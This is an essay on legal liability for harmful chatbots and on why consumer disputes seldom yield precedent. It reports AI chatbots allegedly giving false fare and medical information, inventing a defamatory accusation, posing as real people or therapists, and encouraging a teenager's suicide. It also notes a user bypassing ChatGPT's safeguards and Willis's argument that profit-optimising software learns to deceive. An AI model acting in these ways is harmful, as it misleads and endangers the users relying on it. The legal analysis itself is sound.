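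## Chatbots that mislead or harm their users

Social-media companies can argue that other people wrote the posts that harmed their users, but a company that runs a chatbot has more trouble making that argument because its own software writes the replies. People have sued over a wrong answer about an air fare, an invented accusation of embezzlement and the suicides of teenagers. A tribunal decided the air-fare case in nine pages because the facts fitted an old common-law tort so well.

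### A wrong answer about a fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

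The tribunal decides small claims in British Columbia. Neither side had a lawyer, and Moffatt had not named any legal wrong. Christopher Rivers decided the case from written submissions and treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". Rivers said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The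 damages should have been C$670.88 on his figures, but he made two C$10 mistakes in adding up the fares.

Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of law previously applied to pre-programmed tools. Air Canada's chatbot may itself have been pre-programmed, since the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the airline never explained how the chatbot worked. Rivers did not need to know, because a company is responsible for a careless statement on its website however it was produced.

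The case is a weak precedent. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision, and it does not bind later judges. Air Canada also said its contract terms protected it but did not file them, so the case does not settle whether a well-drafted term would have defeated the claim.

### Is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the makers of Character.AI, an app that lets users exchange messages with invented characters. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motion to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025).

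According to the complaint, the characters wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", appeared to pause for typing, and often insisted they were real people. Setzer used the app for ten months, became attached to a character from *Game of Thrones*, and exchanged messages with it moments before his death. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had once employed the founders and supplied the computing power.

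The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the characters' speech. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, just as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But the company still had to show that the output was speech. To do so, it compared its characters to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which courts have protected.

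Video games are protected as speech because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music. Conway thought the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" do the same. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind most current chatbots.) She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in 2024 whether a decision left to an AI model expresses any human's choice. Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

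AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that Conway was wrong, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. Her own opinion partly supports these criticisms. It quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech" and not "speakers", which suggests that a reader's right need not depend on whether a person wrote the words. But she left the question open for later in the case.

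She also had to decide whether the app was a product. Under Florida's rule of strict liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. Florida's Supreme Court adopted this rule in 1976 from the *Restatement*, a summary of American case law by legal scholars. The *Restatement*'s examples of products include a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. But in 2022 a Florida trial judge had applied the rule to the ride-hailing app Lyft in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver. The judge did so because the claim concerned the app's design, not ideas in the app.

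Conway drew the same line. Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks or any way to exclude indecent content, and the programmed human mannerisms, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions within it. This line is harder to apply to a chatbot than to Snapchat's speed filter because a character's human mannerisms, unlike an age check, consist largely of the words it produces.

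The negligence claim survived because Florida law imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it. A claim under Florida's statute on deceptive and unfair trade practices also survived. Garcia had alleged that the characters claimed to be real and that her son believed them. She also complained that some characters posed as licensed therapists, but did not allege that he believed this. Conway dismissed the claim for intentionally causing emotional distress, partly because the conduct was not directed at Garcia herself.

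No appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling, which remains one trial judge's view of what Garcia might have proved. FIRE notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia. They also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News, which could not obtain the terms. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreement as one "in principle". JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

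### The suits against OpenAI

Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling would encourage more lawsuits. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents alleged that it became his confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his suicide. They claimed product liability, negligence and a violation of California's unfair competition statute. They later alleged that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its safeguards on conversations about self-harm.

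OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its protections, and that its terms barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent. If a court accepts the argument about consent, online companies could use their terms to limit their legal duties to children, as they already use them to control where customers sue.

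Many similar suits followed. By 1 December 2026, San Francisco's Superior Court had 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, including one brought by a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son had died, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes relatives who don't yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

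Some of the newer claims are closer to Moffatt's because they concern bad advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's allegation that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. Both claims will be harder to win than a claim for a fare difference, because the plaintiffs must show that the advice caused the injury and OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

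On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each separately. The same outside lawyers had worked on the complaints. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found long identical passages in the complaints and many similarities to the states' claims against Meta.

### An invented accusation, and the question of Section 230

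In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered gun rights, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT first responded that it could not open links, but then produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon learned that the accusation was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

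Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, two days before Conway's ruling, on three separate grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, since ChatGPT had warned him that it could not read the document and OpenAI warned users about errors.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done, and an error rate above zero did not prove carelessness.
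- He had suffered no loss.

All three answers came from existing defamation law. But Walters had an unusually weak case, since only one person read the accusation and he did not believe it. A false accusation that costs someone a job would be a much harder test of the second ground. If companies can avoid liability by warning users and working to reduce errors, the victim will have no remedy, even though he never saw the warning.

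Cason did not rely on Section 230, and Conway does not list it among the defences in Garcia's case. OpenAI did raise it against the Raines. The statute covers only information that someone else provided, so it fits poorly with sentences a chatbot writes itself. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it would not cover AI-generated content. OpenAI could reply that the user's prompts and other people's writing shape every answer. No appeal court has yet settled the question.

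### A prediction of English law

England has even fewer decisions. Sir Geoffrey Vos, its most senior civil judge, chairs the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which prepared a Legal Statement on liability for unintended harm caused by AI. The Taskforce consulted on a draft in January and February 2026 and published the final text on 7 July, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

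The statement predicts how judges would apply existing law and does not bind courts. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team deliberately avoided saying what the law should be. The statement may still influence judges, who have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. The Taskforce worked out the likely extensions of existing rules over 130 pages without waiting for a dispute, much as a legislature's drafters would.

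It defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that its outputs are hard to predict from its inputs, its reasoning is opaque, and its user has limited control over what it produces. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) notes that the definition does not depend on any particular design, such as a language model. The definition should therefore remain usable for longer than one like "the body of a woman" in Victoria's fertility statute.

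An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be liable, and no company can be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for an employee. Contracts will settle most disputes between the businesses that build, sell and use AI. Other claims will mainly be for negligence, which requires the victim to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and caused a foreseeable loss.

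The Taskforce expects courts to hold careless users liable. The developer of a specialised tool, such as one that reads medical scans, may also owe patients a duty if it should have known that radiologists would miss the tool's errors. The developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to be liable, because it can seldom foresee every use. But according to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable as its system acts with less human input. Even a hospital that chose the tool carefully cannot escape its duty to patients by blaming the supplier.

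A&O Shearman's *AI liability* identifies two surprising legal risks for developers. First, a developer that sends out updates to fix dangers may take on a duty to its users. This resembles how Prodigy was penalised in 1995 for moderating, although A&O Shearman thinks the risk of being sued for *not* fixing a known danger will usually be greater. Second, a developer might in rare cases be liable for creating a "source of danger" that criminals misuse. The Taskforce compares developers of general-purpose AI with knife manufacturers, who know that some buyers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of an AI model could do far more damage than misuse of a knife.

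To prove causation, a claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. That can be difficult if nobody can reconstruct why a system did what it did. The Taskforce suggests that experts could rerun the system with different inputs or safeguards, and that judges could draw inferences against a company that kept no records. Courts have relaxed the test before. In *Fairchild* (2002), workers who had inhaled asbestos at several firms could not prove which firm's dust had caused their cancer, and the House of Lords held that it was enough that each firm had materially increased the risk.

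The final text adds a second route, which Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains. If several parties carelessly contributed to one harm, a claimant may need to show only that the defendant's carelessness "materially contributed" to it. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI.

**False statements.** A court would probably treat a chatbot's statement as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority, so Moffatt would probably win in England too. A provider that labels the output as AI-generated and unchecked is less likely to be responsible for a particular answer. Fraud is harder to apply to chatbots because a person must have known the statement was false or not cared whether it was true. That person need not have read the exact words, but must have been sufficiently involved in setting the chatbot's aims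 or deploying it.

To decide whether a company counts as the publisher of a defamatory chatbot statement, the Taskforce would ask whether it "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A company that reviews its chatbot's output by hand is more likely to meet this test. But Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* says that several common defences will be unavailable for AI-written statements that nobody reviewed.

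A professional may be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have, as well as for using an unsuitable tool or failing to check its work. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who misses a cancer that an extremely effective system would have found. In *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), its response to the draft, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, whose members represent injured people, calls this example too simple. It expects courts to treat not using a tool as negligent only once research and clinical guidelines support the tool.

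### What the prediction leaves open

The Taskforce concludes that England needs no special liability regime for AI, though its own account shows a clear gap for standalone software. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but the Taskforce thinks the Act covers AI only inside a physical object such as a car or robot, because software on its own is probably not "goods". An English parent in Garcia's position would therefore have to prove negligence.

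Judges created strict liability in Florida, so Judge Conway could consider whether an app was similar enough to the products in earlier cases. England's strict liability rules come from a statute, and judges cannot easily read the word "goods" to include a chatbot. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, announced a review of the statute in July 2025.

The lawyers for injured people are more worried about proof. The draft said that if a fridge catches fire, it makes no difference whether a faulty component or its AI caused the fire. The lawyers replied that the manufacturer would blame whoever made the AI chip, probably a company abroad, while the claimant would have the burnt fridge but no access to the software. They also asked who would be liable if a mental-health chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves, which is close to what the American families allege.

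Lavy told the *Law Gazette* that the causation gap was more theoretical than real, because courts had found ways round such problems in the asbestos cases. The injured people's lawyers reply that law firms will hesitate to take claimants' cases while the test remains uncertain, and that a court cannot relax the test until somebody brings a case. The Law Society's chief executive, quoted in CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026), also wants proof to be easier. Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain* adds that the law on harm without negligence remains uncertain.

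Case law also develops one dispute at a time, often over many years, while AI can change within months, as Barrister Magazine's *AI disputes in 2026* observes. The Taskforce's confidence deserves some skepticism, since its job is to promote the use of English law. It concedes in its statement that nobody appears to have applied negligence to an AI failure in England so far.

American scholars have made a more guarded case for the same approach. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan offers a "qualified defense" of using negligence law to govern companies that build general-purpose models, partly because so little regulation applies before they release a model.

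### What legislatures have done

Some American states legislated on chatbots before Conway. In March 2025, Utah passed a law requiring mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI. In May, New York enacted a law on AI companions, which took effect in November. It requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human.

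California's governor signed a broader law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. An operator must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must publish its procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

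SB 243 covers systems that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship, and excludes bots that companies use only for customer service. Air Canada's chatbot would fall outside it. ChatGPT is a harder case because people can use it both for homework help and as a confidant. Dickinson's objection to statutes that name a technology applies here, but SB 243 limits the problem by expressly preserving other legal duties and remedies. Judges can therefore keep developing the common law of negligence for cases the definition doesn't cover.

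On the same day, the governor signed AB 316, which bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies in every Californian court. Rivers had rejected much the same argument from Air Canada twenty months earlier, in one paragraph of a decision that set no binding precedent.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. EU member states and the European Parliament never agreed on it, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

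In October 2024, the EU adopted a second proposal from the same day, the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If a case is too technically complex for a claimant to prove fully, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The injured people's lawyers want these kinds of help in England.

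Under the directive's preamble, software is a product but information is not, so European judges, like Conway, will have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful sentence is a defect in the software or merely information. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt.

The US Congress has discussed making AI developers liable for harm but has not enacted a law to do so. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from December 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

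### Were the courts faster?

| Problem | Early ruling | Legislation |
|---|---|---|
| A company's chatbot gives a customer false information | *Moffatt*, February 2024, 15 months after the conversation | AB 316 rules out one defence, October 2025 |
| A chatbot defames someone | *Walters*, May 2025, two years after the output | None of the laws above |
| A companion chatbot harms a child | *Garcia*, May 2025, about two and a half years after the app's launch | New York, May 2025; California, October 2025 |
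| Is software a product? | Lyft case, 2022; *Garcia*, 2025 | EU directive, proposed 2022, adopted 2024, applies from December 2026 |

Courts were clearly faster than legislatures with false statements, where they could use old rules almost unchanged. They were also quicker to treat software as a product, but only trial courts have done so. The EU took more than four years to do the same, and its rule will then apply in 27 countries.

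Courts were not much faster than legislatures in addressing harm to children. New York's governor signed that state's law about two weeks before Conway ruled, and her ruling only allowed the case to continue. The statutes also require precautions before anyone is hurt, which a negligence suit cannot easily do. But they contain little on compensation for a death, and the families in San Francisco still depend mainly on product liability and negligence.

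The lawsuits also helped to produce the legislation. Megan Garcia's lawsuit made her known to legislators, and she testified in favour of California's bill while her case was pending and no court had decided whether the app was to blame for her son's death. Bennett Moses's point about who lobbies before an injury did not apply to her, because she had already lost her son.

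## Why many disputes never produce a precedent

Case law adapts to a new practice only when somebody sues over it and stays in court until a judge publishes a decision. Most disputes end well before that. Most people who lose money to a deceptive website never reach a judge. Even Megan Garcia's case, in which she had suffered a terrible loss and knew whom to sue, settled before an appeal court could rule.

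### Why nobody sues over $40

Suppose a website hides a $40 renewal charge, and a lawyer would need ten hours at $300 an hour to prove the page deceptive. A customer would spend $3,000 to recover $40. A lawyer who worked for a third of the winnings would earn $13.33. Even a customer certain to win would be better off not suing. Small-claims courts are cheaper, but their decisions, such as the ruling on Air Canada's chatbot, generally don't bind other judges.

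If the website charged 100,000 people $40 each, it took $4 million. If one customer in a thousand sues alone and wins, the company repays $4,000 and keeps the rest. A class action lets one customer sue on behalf of all of them. Suppose the case would take $400,000 of lawyers' time and has an even chance of success. A fee of 25 per cent would be $1 million if the class won, or $500,000 on average, so a lawyer has a reason to take the case. Each customer would get $30 from a win. A judge might also have to decide whether the page was deceptive.

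Real losses are often larger than $40 but still too small to attract a lawyer paid from the winnings. Dickinson, in *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, cites FTC figures that put the median loss from cross-border fraud between $141 and $511. He thinks even $1,500 would not be enough. Turbo Solutions charged that much for a promise to repair people's credit scores and, according to the government's complaint, filed false identity-theft reports for them.

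A legislature can help by making a losing company pay the customer's lawyer. Statutes in California, Massachusetts and other states provide for this, so Dickinson is too sweeping in writing that such awards are typically unavailable for state consumer-protection claims, as they are for common-law fraud.

### Concepcion: a $30.22 tax on free phones

Vincent and Liza Concepcion bought mobile phone service that came with free phones, and the company charged them $30.22 in sales tax on the phones' retail value. They sued AT&T Mobility in 2006, and their case became part of a proposed class action for false advertising and fraud. But their contract required arbitration and allowed customers to bring claims only as individuals.

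California courts can refuse to enforce a contract term that is "unconscionable", meaning roughly that the stronger side imposed it and it is very one-sided. In a 2005 case about Discover Bank, the state's Supreme Court used this doctrine to rule that courts should not enforce a ban on class proceedings in a standard consumer contract if disputes were likely to involve small sums and the customer alleged a deliberate scheme to cheat large numbers of people. Two lower federal courts followed that rule and let the Concepcions stay in court.

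The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by five votes to four in *AT&T Mobility LLC v. Concepcion* (2011). The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes arbitration clauses enforceable except on grounds that apply to "any contract". Justice Antonin Scalia held that the California rule interfered with the Act's purpose, even though it came from a general doctrine. He reasoned that class proceedings make arbitration slower and more formal, and that a company could face an enormous award with almost no right of appeal. By September 2009 the American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers such disputes, had opened 283 class arbitrations. Of these, 162 had been settled, withdrawn or dismissed, and none of the 283 had produced a final award on the merits.

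A statute from 1925 displaced a rule that judges developed 80 years later for mass-market contracts. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, argued that the rule satisfied the statute because it applied equally to bans on class actions in court. He quoted another judge's remark that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30".

Scalia replied that AT&T's contract gave customers a good reason to file claims. If an arbitrator awarded more than the company's last offer, AT&T would pay at least $7,500 and twice the customer's legal fees. The trial judge had thought the Concepcions were better off with this than in a class action. But Breyer pointed out that AT&T could avoid the $7,500 by offering the $30.22. The contract may therefore have worked well for customers who complained, but AT&T could still keep the tax it had collected from everyone else, and no court would have to decide whether a "free"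 phone with a tax bill was deceptive.

### How many contracts have these clauses

The best-known count comes from a 2015 study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency known as the CFPB. It found that very few people pursued individual claims in court or arbitration, while millions received something each year from class settlements. JD Supra gives the share of each market that arbitration clauses covered:

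| Market | Share covered |
|---|---|
| Credit cards | Issuers with 53% of the market |
| Checking accounts | Banks with 44% of insured deposits |
| Private student loans | 86% of agreements |
| Mobile phone service | 88% of contracts |
| Prepaid cards | 92% of agreements |
| Payday loans in California and Texas | 99% of agreements |

In 2017 the agency prohibited financial companies from using these clauses to block class actions, but Congress cancelled the rule within months.

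Later counts cover other kinds of business. A 2019 study by Imre Szalai, which Dickinson cites, found that 81 of the Fortune 100 companies used arbitration clauses with consumers and 78 also barred class actions. It estimated that the clauses covered more than 60 per cent of American online sales. *Mandatory arbitration clauses ranked 2026* (2026), by ConductAtlas, a firm that monitors online terms, found the clauses at 112 of the more than 170 platforms the firm follows. The samples differ too much to show a trend.

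Competition may not discourage such terms. Boyack (2025) studied the online terms of one hundred companies and suggests that where customers lack knowledge and power, companies may compete by copying abusive terms that protect them from costs.

A California statute limits consumer arbitration clauses to disputes arising from the transaction itself (DLA Piper, 2026). It is presumed to apply to contracts made from January 2026. Companies will probably argue that federal law displaces this statute too.

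### Does the law stop growing?

In *The Day Doctrine Died* (2016), the law professor Myriam Gilles considers what would happen to legal rules if every case in one field went to arbitrators. Allan Erbsen explains her thought experiment in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. The arbitrators would have to apply the judges' existing rules but would publish no reasons. Their decisions could not change the rules, which would stay as they were when the cases left the courts. Gilles compares this to musical chairs when the music stops.

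She tested the idea on antitrust, consumer protection and employment discrimination, where judges have developed the law case by case from brief statutes. In many recent cases that refined the law, the parties had a contract with each other. If those contracts had contained enforceable arbitration clauses, the judges would never have written the opinions.

Erbsen accepts the danger but expects doctrine to develop more slowly rather than stop, because some contracts have no valid arbitration clause, government agencies can still sue, and lawyers can look for test cases that arbitration doesn't block. Nobody knows how many cases a field needs to keep developing. He also distinguishes claims that arise only between parties to a contract from those that can arise between strangers.

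Abigail Roberson had no contract with the flour company, Panavision had none with Dennis Toeppen, and Mark Walters sued over a conversation that someone else had with ChatGPT. Arbitration clauses would not have kept these disputes out of court. A subscription trap, by contrast, always involves a customer who has supposedly agreed to something, so arbitration clauses can keep the whole practice away from judges.

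Private decision-makers can also develop law if they publish their reasons, as the domain-name panels do. Gilles thinks consumer arbitrators have little incentive to publish theirs, because companies choose arbitration for its confidentiality and simple procedures. Courts could refuse to confirm awards that lack reasons, but they have not interpreted the Federal Arbitration Act that way.

Gilles has since looked for ways to bring disputes back to court. In *Arbitration In Name Only*, she argues that many clauses are not really arbitration agreements and so fall outside the Act (abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Gilles article*). One of her examples is a clause that the company can change or cancel at any time, like the one in the Maryland tenants' case. Another of her papers argues that courts should treat arbitration clauses like any other contract term. Bookman (2025), in *An End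 to Arbitration Exceptionalism?*, expects this change to be slow because lawyers would have to abandon the assumption that federal courts favour arbitration.

### The reply from mass arbitration

In 2015 the law professor Judith Resnik described "the mass production of arbitration clauses without a mass of arbitrations". She wrote that almost none of the hundreds of millions of people required to use arbitration did so.

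Lawyers have since begun filing arbitration claims in bulk. Consumer contracts typically make the company pay most of the arbitration fees. If 10,000 people each filed a $40 claim and the company had to pay $1,000 in fees per case, it would owe $10 million in fees on claims worth $400,000. The American Arbitration Association's *Mass Arbitration in Transition* reports 104,556 new consumer claims filed in bulk in 2025, including 42,299 against entertainment and gaming companies and 32,203 against retailers.

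Mass arbitration therefore answers the objection that customers with small claims can do nothing, but it does much less to answer Gilles's argument. The association appoints one arbitrator to deal with preliminary disputes for the whole group, and others then decide each claim separately, so even 10,000 awards would set no precedent for the courts. Many groups never reach a decision on their claims. Goodwin, a law firm that defends companies, complains in *Forces of Law 2026* (2025) that the fees push companies to settle before anyone has examined the merits.

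Companies have also rewritten their contracts. *How Companies Are Undermining Mass Arbitration with Strategic “Small Claims” Provisions* (Waisnor and Freiman, 2025) describes terms that require customers to negotiate informally before filing, and others that use small-claims courts. A claim that ends up in a small-claims court is public again but still unlikely to produce a precedent.

### What a settlement leaves undecided

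Cases that avoid arbitration often settle, frequently soon after the judge refuses to dismiss them. At that point nobody has tested the evidence, so other companies don't learn which design caused the harm or what precautions would have been enough. An appeal court has also had no chance to review the judge's view of the law. Garcia's case ended at this stage.

The two sides also have different interests in a precedent. A company that faces hundreds of similar claims may pay extra to settle the one it is most likely to lose on appeal. The plaintiff in that case has little reason to refuse the money to help strangers. The cases that reach judgment may therefore be unrepresentative, a problem that economists have tried to model.

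Erbsen notes that Gilles was building on Owen Fiss, who had warned that settlements deprive the public of judges' explanations of the law. But a settlement may pay injured people years before an appeal would end. A published settlement can also influence other companies, as Amazon's agreement over Prime did by showing them how expensive a difficult cancellation process could become.

### TransUnion: new rights need old harms

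Some statutes address the problem of small losses by awarding a fixed sum to anyone whose rights a company violates. But a violation alone may not be enough to sue in federal court. The Constitution limits federal judges to real disputes, so a plaintiff must have "standing", which requires a concrete injury.

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check through TransUnion, which warned that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The salesman refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name.

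Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained such alerts. For a wilful violation, the Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 without proof of financial loss, plus punitive damages. A jury awarded the class more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the Court that Congress may not "enact an injury into existence" and that the plaintiffs' harm needed a "close historical or common-law analogue", though not an exact duplicate. TransUnion had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, and they could sue because this harm resembled defamation. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to any potential creditor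 during the period in question. Defamation requires publication to somebody else, so the Court found no common-law analogue for their harm and held that they could not claim damages.

The Court also rejected every claim about TransUnion's letters except Ramirez's. The company had sent people their credit files in one letter and told them about the alert in another, which left out the required summary of their rights. Only Ramirez had shown that this harmed him.

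The ruling lets old case law limit new statutes. Congress can prohibit a confusing screen, but it cannot let everyone who saw the screen sue for damages in federal court. A customer who pays a hidden charge has lost money and can easily pass the test. Someone who sees an unlawful renewal notice but cancels before paying will probably fail it, because that complaint resembles the one about the letters.

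Old case law is less static than this suggests. The Court listed the disclosure of private information and intrusion upon seclusion among traditional harms, though both claims grew out of the right of privacy that New York's highest court had refused to recognise in Roberson's case. A harm can therefore become traditional, but the Court warned federal judges not to relax the test to fit "contemporary, evolving beliefs". State courts do not have to apply the federal rule, so some plaintiffs can sue there instead.

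### A different page for every customer

A plaintiff who overcomes these obstacles must still prove deception. Lawyers usually start with a particular advertisement or web page. They may ask the judge or jury to decide how a reasonable consumer would understand it, or have an expert study how people respond to it. The best evidence comes from an experiment that randomly assigns people to see different versions and measures how many people the disputed version misleads.

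Lauren Willis argues in *Deception by Design* (2020) that software is making these methods obsolete. A company can now produce thousands of versions of a page and use a program to select which one each customer sees. The program learns from what people buy. If it is designed only to maximize profit, and deception is profitable, Willis thinks it will inevitably learn to deceive, even if nobody at the company intended that.

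Deception is harder to prove when software chooses the misleading design. There may be no incriminating email, because no employee made the choice. The reasonable-consumer standard is a poor way to judge a page that the software showed only to people likely to fall for it. Researchers may be unable to find test subjects who resemble those people, or to recreate the moment when the page misled them. Nobody can test thousands of versions of a page for a single lawsuit.

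Willis suggests two changes that judges could make without new legislation. They could presume that a company that profited from its customers' false beliefs also caused those beliefs, unless the company proves otherwise. Or they could treat profiting from customers' confusion as unfair, whatever caused it. Under either rule, a plaintiff would not have to find the page that misled each person. A survey might be enough if it showed that many paying subscribers did not know they had subscribed.

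The presumption seems safer because an honest company could rebut it. The second rule could make a company liable for mistakes that a rival or a news report caused. It is also hard to reconcile with the FTC Act's condition about avoidable injuries, since a customer who ignored a clear notice could arguably have avoided the loss.

Courts can examine a few versions of a web page, as the Ninth Circuit did in the JustAnswer case, but not thousands. Variation between versions also makes class actions harder, because class members must share common questions. Without a class action, a consumer who lost $40 can again be left with a claim too small to justify suing alone.

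### Defendants whom customers cannot reach

In a 2024 article, Dickinson groups online schemes by the obstacle that protects them from private lawsuits. He proposes that the FTC concentrate on these schemes and leave the rest mainly to private plaintiffs.

| Type of scheme | Why private suits fail | What the FTC can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fly-by-nighters | They hide their identities or operate from abroad | Exchange evidence with foreign agencies under a 2006 statute |
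| Nickel-and-dimers | They take too little from each victim | Sue even when each loss is small |
| User-interface shapeshifters | Their changing pages make a class action difficult | Demand records of the designs before suing |
| Calculated arbitrators | Their terms require individual arbitration | Ignore the clause, because the agency never agreed to it |

The plan would lead the FTC to favour cases against foreign targets over domestic ones, and cases about small, widespread losses over those about large individual ones. Dickinson calls it a second-best solution. He would prefer legislation that provided fixed damages or lawyers' fees, perhaps with limits on consumer arbitration, but he does not expect it to pass.

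The main difficulty is that fraud reports far outnumber the cases the FTC can bring. Dickinson reports that online-fraud reports to the FTC rose from 181,297 in 2019 to 358,882 in 2023, while the agency can pursue only a few dozen cases a year. Cross-border cases grew from less than 1 per cent of all fraud reports in 1996 to more than 10 per cent in 2023. The FTC put reported losses from fraud of all kinds at $12.5 billion for 2024. Huang (2026), in *Financial Institutions Use Forced Arbitration Clauses to Confuse and Prevent Consumers from Accessing Justice*, reports that complaints to the CFPB reached a record 5.6 million in 2025, though these also cover matters such as credit-report errors and debt collection.

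Better targeting also might not get victims their money back. The FTC has had more trouble obtaining refunds since it lost Scott Tucker's case in 2021, and a fraudster abroad can hide assets from both the agency and private plaintiffs.

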